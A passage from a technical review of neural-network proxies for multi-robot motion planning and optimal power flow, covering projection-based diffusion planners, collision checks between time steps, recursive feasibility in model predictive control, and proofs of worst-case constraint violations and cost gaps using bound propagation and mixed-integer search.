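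An early learned planner, described in *Multi-Agent Motion Planning using Deep Learning for Space Applications* (Yun, Choi and colleagues, 2020), used sequential convex programming and a related relaxation only to produce training data. A ReLU network learned to copy the resulting trajectories, which covered up to ten spacecraft. For one spacecraft and one obstacle, planning time fell from a few seconds to half a millisecond. The root-mean-square error was 0.013, about an eighth of the 0.1 clearance kept by the training trajectories, on a scale where start and goal were 1.41 apart. But the network had learned to avoid collisions only from examples, so nothing limited how large its errors could be.

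### Projection inside a diffusion planner

A diffusion model is a network that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a realistic trajectory remains. Different noise leads to different trajectories, which helps when there are several ways around an obstacle. In *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models*, Liang, Christopher and colleagues (2025) introduced SMD, which applies a projection after every update so that the limits shape the trajectories as they form.

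The projection keeps the convex limits exactly as they are: the start, the goal and the maximum speed. It moves the separation limits into the objective. For each pair of robots and each time step, it measures

$$H = d^2 - \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 + q, \qquad q \ge 0$$

which can be zero only if the robots are at least $d$ apart, because the slack $q$ cannot be negative. Obstacles get the same treatment. The objective then gains a term $\nu H + \rho H^2$ for each limit. After each round the multiplier rises by $\rho H$, so a limit that remains violated weighs more in the next round. The Lagrangian training method adjusts its multipliers in a similar way, but there they apply to the average over all training inputs. SMD adjusts them for the one problem it is solving.

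The test maps measured 2 by 2 units, and most robots had a radius of 0.05. Each configuration had 250 test cases. With three robots, a plain diffusion model succeeded in 78 per cent of cases on an empty map but in only 5 per cent when the map had obstacles. With nine robots and 20 obstacles, SMD succeeded in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for the best earlier method, which combines diffusion with a search algorithm. In a narrow corridor where two robots had to swap places, SMD always succeeded and the other learned methods always failed. With nine robots, SMD succeeded in about 90 per cent of cases on maps of warehouse shelves and slightly more on maps of connected rooms.

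These success rates do not guarantee a collision-free result. Repeated projection has been proved to produce feasible results for convex limits under mild conditions, but the proof does not cover separation limits. At a success rate of 96 per cent, about 10 in 250 cases fail, even though Liang and colleagues had confirmed that each case had a collision-free solution. A planner can check each result and start again from new noise after a failure. If failures were independent, a second attempt would leave 0.16 per cent of cases unsolved, but failures probably cluster on the hardest maps. Repeated attempts also take time, and diffusion models are already slower than networks that produce a result in a single pass.

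### Choosing the route first and the trajectory second

Most of the difficulty in avoiding collisions is deciding on which side to pass each obstacle. One method therefore divides the free space into convex regions and treats them as the nodes of a graph, called a graph of convex sets. The planner picks a sequence of regions from start to goal and a trajectory that stays inside them. Finding the best sequence is a search with many yes-or-no decisions.

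The conventional method first relaxes these decisions by giving each edge of the graph a flow between 0 and 1 instead of choosing or rejecting it. It then samples about ten candidate routes according to the flows, optimises a trajectory for each, and keeps the one with the lowest objective value. *Accelerating Optimization over Graphs of Convex Sets via Neural Network Approximations* (Trivedi, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) replaces the relaxation with a graph neural network that predicts the flows.

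Predicted flows may not balance, so a projection replaces them with the nearest flows for which one unit leaves the start, one unit arrives at the goal, and the flow into every other region equals the flow out. The projection corrects only the route. A second network ranks the candidate routes, and an ordinary solver optimises a trajectory for the best-ranked one, subject to all the trajectory's limits. If the solver finds no feasible trajectory, the planner tries the next route.

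The table gives averages over 100 test flights of a simulated quadrotor through a building with narrow doors and windows.

| Problem | Method | Routes tried | Time (s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex limits | Conventional | 10 | 28.8 | 13.78 |
| Convex limits | Learned flows | 10 | 0.232 | 13.81 |
| Convex limits | Learned flows and ranking | 1 | 0.027 | 17.39 |
| With true acceleration limits | Conventional | 10 | 8.23 | 18.13 |
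| With true acceleration limits | Learned flows | 10 | 1.42 | 18.14 |
| With true acceleration limits | Learned flows and ranking | 1 | 0.164 | 26.11 |

Every method found a feasible trajectory in every test. A wrong prediction by either network can lead to a worse route or a longer search, but the solver still enforces the limits. Using learned flows alone barely reduces route quality. Stopping at the first feasible route saves more time but raises the objective value, which the planner tries to minimise, by 26 and 44 per cent. The thousandfold speed-up on the convex problem also depends on a slow baseline, since a hand-designed planner for box-shaped regions took 0.069 seconds without any network. The tests used single robots and fixed obstacles, so they do not show how the method would keep several vehicles apart.

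An older planner, *MPC-MPNet* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2021), also uses conventional methods to check a network's proposals. The network suggests the next waypoint, a controller computes a movement towards it that obeys the vehicle's dynamics, and the planner discards the movement if it would hit an obstacle. Planning for a simulated quadrotor took 0.46 seconds on average, compared with 144 seconds for a planner that explores at random.

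### Driving decisions among other cars

At each time step, a car on a motorway must be in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of every other vehicle. Each of these four regions is convex, so a planner can use four yes-or-no variables per vehicle and time step to select one. With five surrounding vehicles, 28 time steps and two lane-change variables per step, the planner has 616 yes-or-no variables. In *Equivariant Deep Learning of Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Solutions for Vehicle Decision Making*, Reiter, Quirynen and colleagues (2024) set a limit of 0.2 seconds for each plan. The commercial solver Gurobi exceeded this limit more than half the time and sometimes needed 4 seconds.

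Neural networks trained on 100,000 solved examples predict the yes-or-no variables. With these variables fixed, the rest of the problem is convex and takes a few milliseconds to solve. A wrong prediction can make the problem infeasible, so the solver is allowed to violate the distance limits, but violations add a large penalty to the objective. Ten networks each make a prediction, and the planner keeps the solution with the lowest objective value.

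The last step is a correction that the researchers call a feasibility projector. It looks for a trajectory close to the selected one that stays outside an ellipse around each vehicle, and replaces the ellipses with straight lines in each round, as in sequential convex approximation. Reiter and colleagues prove that the total weighted violation after any round is at most

$$\text{violation at the start} - \text{cost of the changes made so far}$$

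so the correction cannot make the total worse. With a high enough penalty, a trajectory that has become collision-free also stays so in later rounds. The proof does not establish that the correction always reaches a collision-free trajectory. In tests on random traffic situations, just under 10 per cent of the answers from ten networks were infeasible before the correction and almost none afterwards.

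In simulated dense traffic near Cologne, the planner with ten networks always met the 0.2-second limit. Its objective value was 1.5 per cent worse than that of the exact planner. It also had one collision, while the exact planner had none. The collision happened when a car ahead began to change lanes, then turned back halfway. The constraints rely on predicted positions of the other vehicles, so a plan can satisfy all of them and still lead to a crash if a driver does something unexpected. Reiter and colleagues argue that emergency braking would prevent such a collision in reality, but the simulation did not include it.

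### What happens between the time steps

Most of these planners impose distance limits only at separate moments. If two vehicles approach each other head-on at a combined 20 m/s and the planner checks them every 0.1 seconds, they move 2 m relative to each other between checks. They can be 1 m apart just before they meet and 1 m apart just after, so both checks satisfy a 1 m limit even though the vehicles collided in between. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s can also pass through a thin wall while every checked position is in free space.

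One remedy is to require a larger distance at the checks. If the relative velocity $V$ is constant within a step of length $h$, the vehicles are closest halfway between two checks in the worst case. To keep a true distance of $d$, the distance at the checks has to be at least

$$D = \sqrt{d^2 + \left(\tfrac{Vh}{2}\right)^2}$$

which is 1.41 m in the example. The head-on collision can then no longer slip through, because the vehicles would have to cover 2.83 m in one step. If the vehicles accelerate, their relative path bends by at most $Ah^2/8$, where $A$ is the largest relative acceleration. At 10 m/s² this is just over a centimetre and raises $D$ to 1.43 m. The larger distance makes narrow passages harder to use. Checking every 0.01 seconds reduces $D$ to about 1.005 m, but the planner then has ten times as many limits to satisfy.

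A planner can also compute the closest approach within each step. If $r$ is the relative position at the start of the step and $w$ the relative velocity, the distance is smallest at

$$\tau = -\frac{r^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

limited to the range from 0 to $h$. In the example $\tau$ is 0.05 seconds and the distance at that moment is zero, so the check finds the collision. With constant acceleration instead of constant velocity, the squared distance is a fourth-degree polynomial in time, and its minimum is still easy to compute. This test adds no safety margin, but it only detects a collision. The planner still has to change the plan.

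Trivedi and colleagues describe the quadrotor's path with Bézier curves, each defined by a few control points. A Bézier curve never leaves the smallest convex set that contains its control points. If the control points all lie in one obstacle-free convex region, the whole curve does too, even between time steps. The same property can be used to keep two vehicles apart. If both follow Bézier curves of the same degree with the same timing, the difference between their positions is also a Bézier curve, and its control points are the differences between theirs. The vehicles stay at least $d$ apart if all these differences lie beyond a straight line at distance $d$ from the origin. This condition is stricter than necessary, but it needs only a few linear constraints for each piece of the path.

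### Replanning at every step

A vehicle rarely follows a plan to the end, because its surroundings change and the model of its motion is imperfect. Model predictive control therefore replans at every step. The controller measures the current state, plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and applies only the first action.

A feasible plan at one step does not ensure that one exists at the next. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and plans one second ahead. With an obstacle 45 m away, continuing at 20 m/s is feasible because the car covers only 20 m in that second. A second later the obstacle is 25 m away, but the car needs 40 m to stop. Every plan that extends far enough now ends in a collision. The car's controller lacks recursive feasibility, the property that if a feasible plan exists now, one will also exist after the controller applies the first action.

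Controllers usually obtain this property by restricting where a plan may end. For the car, the controller could require every plan to end with the car stopped before the obstacle, which requires a horizon of at least four seconds. At the next step, the car then has a feasible plan, which is to finish the old plan and remain stopped. This assumes that the car applied the planned action exactly. A network that imitates the controller applies a slightly different action, so the car ends up in a slightly different state, from which the old plan may no longer work.

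Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the network's error as a disturbance that the original controller has to tolerate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the action. If an error in the action changes the next state by at most $L_u$ times its size, and an error in the state grows by at most a factor $L_x$ per step, the state after $n$ steps is off by at most

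$$\frac{L_x^n - 1}{L_x - 1}\, L_u\,\varepsilon$$

The controller plans with limits tightened by this amount, much as DeepOPF+ tightens the limits in dispatch. The margin can grow quickly with the horizon. With $L_x = 1.1$ and $L_u\varepsilon = 1$ mm, it is 1.6 cm after 10 steps and 1.16 m after 50.

The network's error then has to stay below $\varepsilon$ at every state, including states between the training examples. Suppose the error at the training examples is at most $\varepsilon_D$, and the outputs of the controller and the network change by at most $L_{\text{MPC}}$ and $L_{\text{NN}}$ per unit of change in the state. The error stays below $\varepsilon$ if every state has a training example within

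$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}}}$$

For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_D = 0.02$ and both rates are 5, then $\delta = 0.008$. If each state variable has a range of 1, a regular grid of examples needs 63 values per variable. A vehicle in a plane has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, so the grid has about 16 million points, each of which requires solving a planning problem. Planning for two vehicles together would take about 250 trillion points. The method is therefore far from practical for a fleet, although training on more examples does not slow the finished network.

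The guarantee also requires the nearby training example to lie in the same region as the current state, one where the controller's action changes smoothly, and spacing alone cannot ensure this. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that these regions can have any shape and that the spacing has to be tuned by trial. Obstacles make this worse because the best action can jump from steering left to steering right when a vehicle's position changes slightly. A network whose output changes at a limited rate cannot follow such a jump, so for some positions it steers in between, towards the obstacle. The method therefore seems better suited to following a route that another planner has already chosen. Alsmeier and colleagues tested it on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, not on a vehicle.

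A projection can also provide recursive feasibility by keeping the vehicle in a control-invariant set, which is a set of states that the vehicle can always remain in by choosing a suitable action. For the car, this is every state in which the distance to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance, $v^2/10$. Suppose the car is 41 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the network's action is to keep that speed. After 0.1 seconds the car would be 39 m away and need 40 m to stop. The projection replaces the action with the nearest one that keeps the car in the set, which is to brake at about 2.5 m/s².

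Recursive feasibility does not ensure that the vehicle reaches its target, because a car that stops and never moves again satisfies every limit. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that such projections do not establish closed-loop stability, which here means that the vehicle settles at its target. Alsmeier and colleagues cite one projection method that also preserves stability, and their own guarantee covers both recursive feasibility and stability. Another option is to give the network's plan to a conventional solver as a starting point. This can retain the original controller's guarantees, but the solver's running time limits the speed-up.

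### Tests on real machines

The results for Πnet's fleet, SMD, the quadrotor and the motorway planner come from computation or simulation. Related methods have been tested on hardware, but on other machines. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) describes a network that imitates model predictive control on a power tool. The controller has to choose an action every millisecond and keep the rotation of a spring below 2.11 radians, because a larger rotation makes the tool rebound. Exact model predictive control consistently missed the one-millisecond deadline, while the network met it. In simulation, a simpler speed controller repeatedly exceeded the spring limit. The network also kept to the limits on the physical tool, but the evidence that it does so is statistical, from sampled runs.

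Kicki, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Kinodynamic Planning on the Constraint Manifold with Deep Neural Networks*, used a network to plan shots for a robot arm playing air hockey. The trajectory formula makes the start and end states exact. All other limits, such as those on joint speed and torque, appear only in the training loss, whose weights adjust during training. The real arm hit the puck faster and more accurately than with an earlier specialised planner, and it could replan during a movement. But there was no later step to correct any plan that broke the limits, so the results support the method only for shots like those tested.

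## Proving a bound on violations for every input

Random tests can miss the inputs at which a proxy fails, so verification searches the whole input region $X$ for the worst one. For a trained network with output $\hat{y}(x)$ and a limit written as $g_j(y, x) \le 0$, the worst-case violation is

$$\nu_j = \max_{x \in X} \; \max\left(0, \; g_j(\hat{y}(x), x)\right)$$

Computing this maximum exactly can take too long, so researchers calculate lower and upper bounds on it. The violation at any input that breaks the limit is a lower bound, because the worst case is at least as bad. A proof that no input causes a violation larger than some value gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, that value is the worst-case violation.

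Consider a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and the output

$$y = \max(0, \; 2x-1) + \max(0, \; 1-2x)$$

Suppose the output $y$ must not exceed 0.9. It falls from 1 at $x=0$ to 0 at $x=0.5$, then rises to 1 again at $x=1$. A tester who samples only inputs between 0.1 and 0.9 sees outputs of at most 0.8 and finds no violation. At $x=0$ the output is 1, so the worst-case violation is at least 0.1. The remaining step is to prove that no input gives a larger violation.

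### The exact encoding of a ReLU

Let $z$ be the number that enters a ReLU unit and $h = \max(0, z)$ the number that leaves it. If $z$ always lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, four linear inequalities and a variable $b$ that can only be 0 or 1 describe the unit exactly:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,b, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-b)$$

When $b = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h = z$, and when $b = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$. A unit whose $z$ never changes sign doesn't need a $b$, because its output is already a linear function of $z$.

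If the limit is linear in the network's output, encoding every unit this way turns the search for the worst input into a mixed-integer linear program. In the example, exactly one of the two units is on, except at $x = 0.5$. Whichever unit is on, the largest output is 1, so the worst-case violation is exactly 0.1.

A solver can't try every combination on a larger network, so it first lets each $b$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a ceiling. It then fixes the $b$'s one at a time and discards every branch whose ceiling is below the best floor. The speed of this search depends heavily on $l$ and $u$. With the true values of −1 and 1, the relaxed example has a maximum of 1. With −10 and 10, which are also valid, its maximum is 10, and the solver must branch more to lower it.

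The proof has to cover any repair step as well. Clipping a raw output $a$ to a generator's range, for example, takes two more ReLUs:

$$p = \bar{p} - \max\left(0, \; \bar{p} - \underline{p} - \max(0, \; a - \underline{p})\right)$$

ReLUs can also combine many limits into one. Since $\max(v_1, v_2) = v_1 + \max(0, v_2 - v_1)$, a few extra layers can output the largest violation. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses an exact transformation of this kind to check all the limits in a single search.

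### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes an upper bound without solving an optimisation problem. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through each layer. In the example, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because it ignores that both units depend on the same $x$ and can't both output 1.

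CROWN keeps track of that dependence by placing each ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

For both units in the example, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$, which equals $x$ for the first unit and $1-x$ for the second. The sum of their outputs is therefore at most 1 for every $x$, and the upper bound now equals the lower bound.

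In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. At each layer, it replaces a unit with its upper line if the unit raises the output and with its lower line if the unit reduces it, then substitutes the previous layer's formula. This gives a single linear function of the inputs, and the sign of each coefficient shows which end of that input's range is worst. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, this takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

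The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line is a free choice, and a bad choice can make the ceiling useless. Take the network for the three-generator grid that has its kink at 146 MW instead of 145. For demands $D$ from 100 to 200 MW, the flow on its line is $D - \max(0, D-146)$. The ReLU reduces the flow, so its lower line gives the ceiling

$$D - \alpha\,(D - 146)$$

The ceiling is 200 MW with $\alpha = 0$, 173 MW with $\alpha = 0.5$, and 146 MW, the true maximum, with $\alpha = 1$. The optimised form, α-CROWN, tightens the ceiling by adjusting all the slopes with gradient descent. Here it would prove that the network never overloads the line by more than 1 MW.

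### Branch and bound

Sometimes no choice of slopes brings the ceiling down to the true maximum. In the correct hand-built network, generator 2 produces $\max(0, D-100) - \max(0, D-145)$. Over all demands from 0 to 205 MW, its true maximum is 45 MW, and its limit is 80 MW. Interval bounds give a ceiling of 105 MW, so they cannot rule out a violation of up to 25 MW. The best linear ceiling is 74.3 MW, which proves that the limit holds but is still 29.3 MW above the true maximum.

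Branch and bound splits the region and bounds each part separately. Below 100 MW, both units are off and generator 2 produces nothing. Above 100 MW, the first unit is always on, so it no longer needs an approximation. This single split lowers the upper bound to 45 MW, which is the exact maximum.

The program α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes with this kind of splitting. It can split an input's range or split a ReLU into its two states. When it splits inputs, a common rule is to choose the input with the largest product of coefficient and range, because that input contributes most to the bound. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The program first searches for an input that breaks the limit, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and starts splitting only if neither step gives an answer. If time runs out, the result is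 inconclusive.

α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One of the competition's benchmarks is an AC-OPF proxy. It asks whether violations of the power balance and of line, generator and voltage limits stay below a chosen threshold when the loads vary around a known feasible case.

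### A bounded violation is still a violation

A paper can report a limit as verified when it has proved only an upper bound on the violation. For the network with two units, an input reaches the upper bound of 0.1, so the network does break the limit. The interval bound of 2 allows a violation of up to 1.1, but by itself doesn't show that any violation occurs. Only an upper bound on the violation that is zero or within the stated tolerance proves that the limit holds.

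Rounding makes even a proven bound of zero violation less certain. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on a computer that rounds, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side. In the competition, an input refutes another program's proof only if the network's output, computed on a fixed reference system, breaks the limit with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues don't penalise a near miss of up to 0.0001, but they don't let it overturn a proof either. The specification for the three-generator grid has the same tolerance, 0.0001 per unit.

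### The first proofs for DC-OPF

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) were the first to search for the worst-case violations of an OPF proxy. They trained networks with three layers of 50 units for seven grids of 9 to 300 buses, and let every load vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. The slack generator made up any imbalance, so errors appeared as violations of generator and line limits. The table compares the largest violation in all 100,000 training and test samples with the result of the mixed-integer search, each averaged over five networks.

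| Buses | Generator limits, samples (MW) | Generator limits, search (MW) | Line limits, samples (MW) | Line limits, search (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was 32.7 times the largest one in the samples, and the worst generator violation was almost a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. On the 57-bus grid, the search found that no input could overload a line. These searches took about five minutes on a laptop, including the time to compute the bounds on the units.

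One shortcut weakens the claim that the results are exact. If a unit was always on or always off in the samples, Venzke and colleagues fixed it in that state, which removed more than half of the yes-or-no variables. But a unit that never switches in 100,000 samples may still switch in an unsampled corner of the region. To make the result a proof, they would have to use bounds to show that none of these units can switch.

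The worst inputs lay at the edges of the input region. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the region from 60–100 per cent to 68–92 per cent without retraining, every worst-case figure for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell by more than 80 per cent. A developer can therefore reduce the worst case by training a proxy on a wider region than it will face in operation. This does not help if the grid operates near the edge of the range for which solutions exist. Venzke and colleagues did not go above 100 per cent because the DC-OPF problem then often had no feasible solution.

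### Larger grids and the gap between floor and ceiling

Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, tightened both the lower and upper bounds on the worst violation. To raise the lower bound, they took the 50 worst inputs in the dataset and changed the loads in small steps in the direction that increased the violation, clipping them to the allowed range after each step. To reduce the upper bound, they used α,β-CROWN to compute $l$ and $u$ for each ReLU. They then ran Gurobi with a five-hour limit to close the gap between the two bounds. Their networks did not use a slack generator, so the main risk was a power imbalance, shown here as a percentage of maximum total demand.

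| Buses | Worst in dataset (%) | After gradient search (%) | Floor after 5 hours (%) | Ceiling after 5 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.24 | 13.64 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
| 793 | 8.68 | 28.89 | 29.71 | 61.76 |
| 1,354 | 24.48 | 24.67 | 24.69 | 24.69 |
| 2,869 | 11.91 | 23.00 | 23.01 | 77.75 |

The average imbalance in the tests was below 0.3 per cent for all four networks. On the 300-bus grid, the proved worst-case imbalance is about 3,400 MW, more than 60 times the average. The difficulty of a proof doesn't depend on grid size alone, since Gurobi took just over two hours to prove this worst case but only two and a half minutes to prove the one for the 1,354-bus grid.

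On the other two grids, the floor and the ceiling remained far apart. The worst imbalance of the 2,869-bus network could be between 23 and 78 per cent of maximum demand. The gaps were also wide for line limits on these grids, with floors of 36 and 42 per cent of a line's capacity and ceilings of 64 and 124 per cent. Better bounds on the units helped a great deal. With the weaker interval bounds, the ceiling on the imbalance of the 300-bus network was still 41 per cent after five hours.

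The lower bounds on the worst violation already show that a proxy can miss almost a quarter of demand. However tight the upper bound is, an operator would have to repair the proxy's dispatches before sending them to generators. A repair formula such as the one in E2ELR would remove the imbalance but change the line flows, so the line limits would need a new proof.

### Training on proved bounds for AC-OPF

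Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark extended verification to AC-OPF and also used the bounds to train the networks. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues tested grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, with every load between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. They sampled 55,000 cases per grid and kept 5,000 of them for testing. The loads in these samples tended to rise and fall together, whereas the proofs let each load vary independently.

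The study compares two designs. In the power design, which uses completion, the network predicts only each generator's active power and voltage, and an iterative power flow calculation supplies the remaining quantities. Bound propagation can't pass through that calculation, so the proofs cover only the two predicted quantities.

In the voltage design, the network predicts the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at every bus. Currents are then a matrix times the voltages, and power is a sum of products of voltages and currents. These formulas let Giraud and colleagues bound active and reactive generation, line currents and all voltages. But the predicted voltages may imply a different demand from the real one, and changing a generator's output can absorb the difference only at buses that have a generator.

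Bound propagation needs straight lines around the curved formulas too. For a product $xy$ of two numbers with known ranges, McCormick envelopes provide them:

$$xy \ge \underline{x}\,y + \underline{y}\,x - \underline{x}\,\underline{y}, \qquad xy \ge \bar{x}\,y + \bar{y}\,x - \bar{x}\,\bar{y}$$

$$xy \le \bar{x}\,y + \underline{y}\,x - \bar{x}\,\underline{y}, \qquad xy \le \underline{x}\,y + \bar{y}\,x - \underline{x}\,\bar{y}$$

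If $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $y$ between 0 and 2, the envelopes allow the product at $x = y = 1$ to take any value from 0.9 to 1.1. Narrower ranges for $x$ and $y$ reduce this error. Giraud and colleagues approximated the magnitude of a voltage or current with parts $a$ and $b$ as the larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$ plus 0.414 times the smaller. This never underestimates the magnitude and overestimates it by at most about 8 per cent.

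They trained each network in two versions. The ordinary version minimised prediction error plus penalties for violations on the samples. The other version added the average ceiling over all components of each type:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \Lambda \sum_c \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{n=1}^{N_c} \bar{\nu}_{c,n}$$

Here $\bar{\nu}_{c,n}$ is CROWN's upper bound on the violation at component $n$, such as one generator or line, over the whole input region. This bound has a gradient with respect to the weights, so training can lower it. For the voltage design, the researchers added the bounds for voltages and currents to the loss after 50 passes through the data, and those for generation after 300. By then the ranges of voltage and current were narrower, which made the McCormick envelopes tighter. After 500 of the 1,000 passes, the researchers also set half the weights to zero.

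To find the final ceiling, they ran α,β-CROWN inside a binary search. Suppose the search starts with the range 0 to 1. If the program proves that no violation exceeds 0.5, the upper end moves down to 0.5. If it then finds an input with a violation of 0.3, the lower end moves up to 0.3. If it next runs out of time while testing 0.4, the lower end moves up to 0.4 even though nobody has found a violation that large. Only the upper end of the final range is therefore proved. The whole search could take 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones.

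The next table gives the results for the power design, in per unit. A generator violation of 1 per unit is 100 MW on a base of 100 MW.

| Buses | Generator power, worst in test | Generator power, ceiling, ordinary training | Generator power, ceiling, trained on bounds | Generator voltage, ceiling, ordinary training | Generator voltage, ceiling, trained on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.02 |
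| 118 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 793 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 | 2.83 | 0.09 |

Training on bounds reduced the proven maximum violations of generator power limits by 45 to 89 per cent and those of generator voltage limits by at least 95 per cent. The average cost and the speed did not change, and training took about as long as before.

Whether a violation of 0.10 per unit is small depends on the allowed voltage range. If voltages must stay between 0.95 and 1.05, a ceiling of 0.10 on violations would allow voltages as low as 0.85 or as high as 1.15, and 0.10 is the width of the allowed range itself. The 0.02 ceiling on the 57-bus grid is a fifth of that range. The 118-bus grid is the only one where the proof rules out a violation, to two decimal places.

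The proofs for the power design also do not cover line limits, which its networks violated most severely in the tests. On the 300-bus grid, the network trained on bounds overloaded a line by up to 1.77 per unit in the 5,000 test cases, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network.

The next table shows voltage design results for the networks trained on bounds. Each cell gives the worst violation in the test, followed by the proved upper bound, both in per unit.

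| Buses | Generator active power | Generator reactive power | Line current | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.30; 0.73 | 0.20; 3.90 | 0.00; 0.00 | 0.00; 0.13 |
| 118 | 1.48; 2.32 | 0.18; 2.53 | 0.04; 0.61 | 0.02; 0.38 |
| 300 | 3.70; 17.20 | 0.67; 9.22 | 0.36; 0.71 | 0.08; 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.76; 4.66 | 0.54; 6.72 | 0.08; 2.12 | 0.05; 0.35 |

The clearest success is on the line limits of the 57-bus grid, where the proof rules out any overload. For the ordinary network on that grid, the proved upper bound on line violations was 10.96. Elsewhere, the upper bounds on voltage violations are wider than a 0.10 band, and some limits are violated even in the tests. The proved line figures may not be on the same scale as the test figures, because the study's formula for the proved violation subtracts squared currents.

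When the voltage design is not trained on bounds, its ceilings are too high to give almost any information about the network. For active power on the 793-bus grid, which has a nominal load of 13,218 MW, the ceiling was 3,820 per unit (382,000 MW), while the worst violation in the test was 0.75 per unit. The proof method loses precision at every product and every square, and small errors in voltage can become very large errors in current. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 per unit, where a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50.

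They also shrank the input region step by step to see how the bounds on violations changed. For the power design, almost all the bounds fell close to zero. For the voltage design, large bounds remained even when the loads could hardly vary, which suggests that much of their remaining size comes from the proof method rather than the range of inputs.

Because the loss averages over components, it can also leave a few of them with large violations. In the voltage design for the 118-bus grid, the bound on the violation was below 0.5 per cent of the generator's capacity for more than 70 per cent of the generator limits, but it was nearly 11 per cent for one generator.

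Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first to verify all operational constraints of large AC-OPF proxies. Those constraints are the limits on generation, voltage and current, but not power balance at buses without a generator. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage network trained on bounds matched individual active loads to only 84.9 per cent on average and reactive loads to 72.0 per cent, compared with 89.5 and 81.7 per cent for the ordinary network. The average cost for all these networks was within a few per cent of the solver's, but that comparison means little when a network's solution serves a different demand from the one specified.

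They suggest clamping generator outputs to their limits, since operators control them directly. This removes the generator violation, but in the power design the slack generator would have to make up the difference, and no proof covers its final output. In the voltage design, the clamped output would no longer match the predicted voltages.

### Proving a bound on cost

A proxy with a repair layer can give a feasible answer for every input, but some of those answers can cost much more than the optimum. Finding the largest extra cost requires comparing the proxy's answer with the optimum at every input, and the optimum is itself the result of a minimisation. Earlier methods included the conditions for an optimal answer in the search, which added many yes-or-no variables. With such a method, Venzke and colleagues needed about 26 minutes for the 118-bus grid and could not finish the 162-bus grid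 in three hours.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, found that the inner minimisation is unnecessary. They solve

$$\max_{x \in X, \; y} \; c(x, \hat{y}(x)) - c(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in C(x)$$

where $y$ can be any feasible answer. The solver is looking for the largest difference, so it will choose the cheapest $y$ by itself. If it chose a more expensive one, replacing it with a cheaper one would increase the difference, so the choice would not have been a maximum. The argument doesn't require convexity, and the researchers also applied it to a proxy for the knapsack problem, which selects the most valuable items that fit a weight limit.

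For the three-generator grid, such a search finds the demand at which the linear decision rule's cost exceeds the optimum by the most. For a demand $D$ from 100 to 200 MW, the rule's dispatch costs $27.5D - 550$ dollars an hour. The optimal cost is $20D - 1{,}000$ up to 145 MW and $50D - 5{,}350$ above it. The difference is 1,200 dollars an hour at 100 MW and 300 at 200 MW, so checking only the ends of the range would miss the peak of 1,537.50 at 145 MW, where the rule costs 81 per cent more than the optimum.

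Chen and colleagues tested E2ELR proxies, in which only the line limits are soft. All loads shared a common factor that could vary by up to 20 per cent, and each load could vary by another 5 per cent. On the 57-bus and 118-bus grids, every search finished within a minute. On the 300-bus grid, the search took about a minute with the common factor fixed and almost three hours when it could vary by 5 per cent. When the factor could vary by 10 or 20 per cent, the search did not finish within six hours. No search finished on the 1,354-bus grid.

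| Buses | Range of the common factor (%) | Largest extra cost found (dollars) | Ceiling (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±5 | 651,164 | 651,164 |
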